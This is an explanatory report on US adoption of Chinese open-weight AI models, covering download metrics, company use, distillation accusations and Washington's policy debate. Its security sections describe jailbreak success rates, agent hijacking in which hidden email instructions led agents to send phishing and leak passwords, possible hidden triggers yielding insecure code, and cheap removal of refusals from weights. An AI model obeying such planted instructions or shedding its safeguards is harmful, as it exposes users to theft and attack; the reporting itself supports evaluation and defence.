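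OpenRouter is a small and probably unusual part of the market. Its figures exclude the developers' own services, the large clouds, private servers and consumer apps, and because it makes switching models easy, it is likely to attract people who compare prices. It handles 210 trillion tokens a week, or 30 trillion a day. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the American hosting company Fireworks says it processes more than 40 trillion a day for its customers' customized models alone. Lambert considers all existing measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

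### Downloads adjusted for size and age

Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric to compare models of different sizes fairly. They sort models into seven size classes. For each class, they compare how many downloads the leading models had reached at a given age, such as 7 or 90 days, and take the tenth-highest count. A new model's score is its downloads at that age divided by this count. A score of 1 means the model is keeping pace with the tenth most popular model of its size. They use tenth place rather than the average because one extremely popular model can raise the average about tenfold.

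Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 166,000 downloads after 7 days. The cutoff for models of 1 to 5 billion parameters at that age was about 24,000, so the model's score (its downloads divided by the cutoff) was about 7. After 30 days it had 2.4 million downloads, but the cutoff had risen to 500,000, so its score fell to 4.8.

Among large models, the metric favours an American one:

| Model | Country | Size class (parameters) | Score at 7 days | Downloads at 90 days | Score at 90 days |
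|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | US | 100–250 billion | 19.19 | 10.3 million | 21.68 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | China | 100–250 billion | 4.16 | 372,000 | 0.78 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | Over 250 billion | 1.64 | 10.4 million | 9.55 |
| GLM-5 | China | Over 250 billion | 5.93 | 8.1 million | 7.43 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | China | Over 250 billion | 4.22 | 6.4 million | 5.85 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | Over 250 billion | 0.41 | 648,000 | 0.59 |

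OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did far better for its size than DeepSeek V3.2, and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B also started at about 17. Lambert and Brand take this as a sign that American models remain relatively popular.

The scores exaggerate the American advantage, though. After 90 days Kimi K2.5 had slightly more downloads than gpt-oss-120b but less than half its score, because the cutoff for models above 250 billion parameters is more than twice as high. OpenAI had chosen a size with little competition. A score at 90 days can also miss most of a large model's downloads. V3.2 scored low, but Lambert and Brand's own list for May 23, 2026 gives it 16 million downloads, about 25 times its total at 90 days. Companies may have adopted it late, or automated requests may have inflated the number.

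Newer American releases have not repeated OpenAI's success. By the fall report, after more than three months, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million downloads and Meta's Muse-Glimmer had 1.25 million. Both models have about 30 billion parameters. Dividing their downloads by May's 90-day cutoff for that size, roughly 1.45 million, would give scores of about 1.7 and 0.9. Qwen3.5-35B scored 8.75 after 60 days.

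### Why developers switched

Some developers moved from closed models to open ones, and others moved from Llama to Chinese models. The first group moved mainly for price and control. GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million output tokens and Claude Fable 5 costs $50, though GLM-5.2 scored higher on one test of web page design. According to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, the bank UBS found in June 2026 that about 60% of companies were limiting their AI spending in some way. Many companies now send only hard tasks to the most expensive models and simple ones to cheaper models, some of them Chinese. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also lists privacy and the ability to inspect and modify a model as reasons to choose open models.

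None of this explains why anyone would leave Llama, whose weights are also free. Interconnects attributes the Chinese models' success mainly to their being the most capable open models, with licenses, sizes and documentation as secondary reasons. That explanation is convincing for large models, but users of small ones often care more about finding a model that fits their hardware. Llama has nothing below 1 billion parameters, a range in which Qwen3-0.6B alone had 108 million downloads by May.

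Frequent releases helped too. Hugging Face found that interest in a new model peaks almost at once and lasts about six weeks on average. Alibaba and DeepSeek kept giving developers new models to try, while Meta released no successor to the poorly received Llama 4 until Muse-Glimmer, sixteen months later. But many developers kept using the Llama models they already had. In May 2026, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then almost two years old, was still the most downloaded model of its size, ahead of Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's small share of new derivatives suggests that it lost ground mainly among people starting new projects.

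The American companies Airbnb and Cursor also use Chinese models. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, has called the model good, fast and cheap. According to Interconnects, Cursor fine-tuned the Composer model for its coding tool from a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model. It built a later version on Kimi. Both companies have since come under investigation in Washington. Their use of these models barely affects the download counts, because a company can serve millions of customers from one copy.

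Hugging Face's summer report found that most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese models, or adaptations of them to particular chips. The main original American models of this size were Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models and Trinity-Large, from the startup Arcee AI. The chipmaker AMD published more than 200 models, many of them conversions of very large ones, but no original model of this size.

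A conversion is weaker evidence of dependence than a fine-tuned model. AMD converts popular models so that they run well on its chips, and it would presumably do the same for a popular American one. But AMD's copy of a Chinese model counts as an American release when models are classified by the country of the company that uploaded them.

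## The American dispute over security and policy

No general federal ban stops American companies from downloading and running Chinese open-weight models. The main federal restriction so far came in October 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek's technology from civilian agencies' computer systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Many in Washington want to go further, but they worry about different problems, and a measure that solves one may do nothing about the others.

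### Data sent to China, and censorship

People who use DeepSeek's own app send their text to servers in China, where the authorities could demand it. A company can avoid this by running a model's weights elsewhere, as Airbnb does with its customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. The two House committees that investigated Airbnb accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A rule about where services are hosted would address this risk without restricting the weights.

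Censorship is harder to avoid because training puts it into the weights. The main evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the weights itself. A filter on DeepSeek's website therefore can't explain the result.

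The political slant of a model's answers can vary widely with the language of the conversation. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, its answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, according to NIST. An Airbnb guest asking for a refund in English is unlikely to notice the slant, but a school that uses the model to teach Taiwan's history has more reason to worry. The school could fine-tune the model to reduce the slant, but would first have to know which topics to check.

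### Weak safeguards and hidden triggers

CAISI also tested how easily outsiders could manipulate DeepSeek's models. With a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that the model reads during a task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords.

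For a company that lets a model read its customers' email, this is probably a more serious problem than censorship. But it isn't inherent to Chinese models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the 31 public hijacking attacks tried on Zhipu's model succeeded. GLM-5.2 also held out longer than other open models against attacks tailored to it, though not as long as the closed American models. CAISI tested those closed models with their developers' extra filters, which downloaded weights don't include, so part of the remaining gap comes from whether a model is closed or open rather than whether it is American or Chinese.

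A hidden trigger is a word or situation that makes a model behave differently, for example by writing code with a security hole. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes research, cited by the House committees, in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Someone may have planted this behavior, or it may be a side effect of training the models to avoid those topics. A side effect seems more likely, since a saboteur who wanted access to American companies would choose a trigger that came up in those companies' work.

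CAISI has not reported finding a planted trigger that would make DeepSeek or GLM-5.2 misbehave. Its tests would probably miss one, because the model would behave normally until the trigger appeared. Any developer could plant one, but the particular worry about Chinese labs is that their government could order them to. Companies can limit the damage by reviewing all AI-written code.

### Cyber capability in anyone's hands

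CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. It was about as good overall as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. The table gives some of CAISI's scores, in percent. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that the company had considered too dangerous for general release. CAISI tested versions of the American models without their outer safeguards, so that refusals would not lower their scores.

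| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits for known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Solving hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
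| Answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

Kimi K3 did better a few weeks later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders.

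Open models are catching up with closed ones in cybersecurity. AISI, the British institute, estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models from most of 2025. In August Zhipu announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu then released the weights under the MIT license.

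In September, NIST identified Zhipu's newest open-weight model, presumably GLM-5.3, as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. A November report by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China cites this finding. It also includes a stronger claim, from an unnamed American AI developer, that the model could build complete exploits on its own about as well as Mythos Preview. The developer has a competitive interest in making this claim, but the speed of earlier progress makes it believable. Bot Mutiny adds that the model at first refused roughly 95% of harmful requests, and that about $4,400 of work reduced this to 3–6%.

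Any sufficiently capable open-weight model carries this danger, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, and the developer can't cut off their access. The committees point to a series of breaches at South Korean banks in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An equally capable American open model would have worked just as well. Forbidding American companies to use Chinese models wouldn't stop attackers, and it would take a useful tool away from defenders. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that defenders can use open models to review code and investigate incidents.

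### Commercial dependence

The committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen argue that models could be worse, because people adapt and rename them until nobody can tell where they came from. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, sold its Composer 2 model under its own name, and the public didn't learn of the model's Moonshot origins until an independent developer noticed them.

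The delivery company DoorDash gave the committees the best evidence on how hard it is to switch. It had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could replace most of the others almost immediately. That is much easier than replacing equipment on thousands of cell towers. A downloaded model also keeps working if the lab raises its prices. But it goes out of date, and later versions may have stricter licenses or, if Beijing limits exports, be unavailable.

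### The distillation dispute

American labs and officials say that Chinese labs owe much of their progress to covert distillation of closed American models. House committee chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar accept that distillation can be legitimate, but they object to the use of fake accounts and proxy networks and to breaches of the American companies' terms (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026).

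On April 23, 2026, the White House science office accused China in a memo of stealing AI secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax earlier that year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, the office's director, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot may have run a covert platform for distillation and had trained models on advanced systems it was not authorized to obtain.

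The most detailed official accusation is a joint advisory that the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal civilian cybersecurity agency, issued on September 8. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly spread their requests across the developers' own services, cloud companies and resellers that hide their customers' identities. The agencies advised American labs to improve detection, change how their models respond to suspected distillers and share intelligence with one another.

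OpenAI, Google and Anthropic base their public reports on activity they saw on their own services, according to The Edge Singapore. Outsiders can't check those reports without the account records. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested, based on the model itself, that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Zhipu didn't respond to a request for comment from Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called the White House's charge "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. Three rival American labs and three agencies describe much the same activity, so large-scale distillation very likely took place.

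It is less clear how much of the Chinese models' ability distillation explains. The agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop. Training on another model's outputs can transfer a lot of skill, as the small distilled versions of R1 showed, but those versions started from models that already had broad training. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even 100 billion tokens of American output would be less than 1% of that. Such a small share could still matter, because a lab would use those tokens to teach its most valuable skills, such as coding. Distillation could plausibly explain much of a model's polish and some of its reasoning, but it can't explain the model's design or how efficiently the lab trained it.

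CAISI's results are compatible with some imitation. GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public bug-fixing test but 36 points behind on the private programming test. A model that had copied good answers to familiar problems might show this pattern, but so might one whose developer had trained it with the public tests in mind. Chinese labs also buy training data openly. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees cite a Forbes report that American data companies sell Chinese labs about $500 million worth a year.

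### From Zhipu's listing to the talk of a ban

In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, so American companies need a license to export controlled technology to it. The listing doesn't stop Americans from using Zhipu's models, and CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American open-weight models and directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese ones. Lambert then launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) to press for American labs that would train leading open models. Its supporters want researchers and companies to have a domestic model worth building on, and a ban on Chinese models would not provide one.

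Kimi K3 renewed interest in stronger measures in July 2026. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), officials discussed regulatory pressure, cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases as alternatives to a ban. In 2025, the Commerce Department had also considered adding several more Chinese labs to the Entity List. According to the article, listing them would effectively block American access to their technology, but Zhipu's case suggests otherwise.

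A general ban would also face legal objections. Presidents usually restrict foreign technology under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's 2020 orders against TikTok, and it might cover published weights too. Opponents could also argue that a ban on sharing weights restricts speech. Congress could pass a new law, like the TikTok law that the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. But the Court relied heavily on concern about the data TikTok collected from Americans, which hardly applies to a model running on an American company's own server.

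Several narrower measures are still proposals. Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would extend the DeepSeek order to all AI models from countries the government considers foreign adversaries, but Congress had not passed it when the order came out. In April, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed sanctions for improper distillation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes another bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

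In November, officials were also considering a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes the rule as a way to discourage the use of Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing, and says it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Airbnb replied that most of its AI uses American models and that it runs the few Chinese ones through approved American providers, according to Yam News's *防堵技術滲透* (2026). The Chinese embassy objected to turning trade and technology into political issues.

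Disclosure would help customers who care about a model's origin. But they couldn't learn from a label alone whether their data stays in the United States or whether anyone has tested the model, which matter more to their safety.

### The House investigation and its report

The House investigation began on April 29, 2026, with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere. The chairmen told Airbnb that companies adopting Chinese models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". By July they sounded more understanding. In a letter to DoorDash, they acknowledged that companies might choose these models for their ability, price and flexibility, and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive uses (quoted in House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). Experts quoted in the Chinese state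 newspaper Global Times called the inquiry political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers (*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

The committees published their report, "Beijing's AI Playbook", on November 20. They found that American companies widely use Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that this use is hard to track. They also concluded that Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, that Beijing supports open release to make other countries dependent, and that the risks are growing. As evidence of military use, they cited a July tender for a Chinese army cyber training facility that required DeepSeek. The tender shows that the army values the model, but it is little evidence of whether a copy running in California is safe, since any army can download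 any open model.

The chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want to keep Chinese models out of the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure, and out of government systems and contractors' federal work, with waivers only in narrow cases. They also want regular government testing and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) doesn't list a general ban on private use among the main recommendations.

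Of these, the bill of materials best fits the problem the investigation uncovered, because it would have told Cursor's customers what Composer 2 was built on. The federal restrictions are also reasonable for sensitive work, where a rare hidden fault could do great harm. They seem excessive for a contractor that uses a small Qwen model to sort its office mail, and the waiver process would matter a great deal in such a case.

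### American alternatives

The chairmen also want Washington to give American developers of open models access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Advocates of American open models are most likely to welcome this part of the chairmen's program, and it would help with censorship and dependence. It would not reduce cyber misuse and might increase it, because attackers could also use the better American models.

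In the ranking the committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon's Ergo, which came out after the report, still trails the best Chinese model but is close enough for many companies. They can also choose Inkling, Nemotron or Muse-Glimmer, and some uses, such as customer service bots, don't need the strongest model. Download figures suggest few developers have switched to them so far. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, expects companies to keep choosing lower costs over security. If he is right, American open models will have to compete on price, and the federal computing that might make them cheaper has so far only been recommended.
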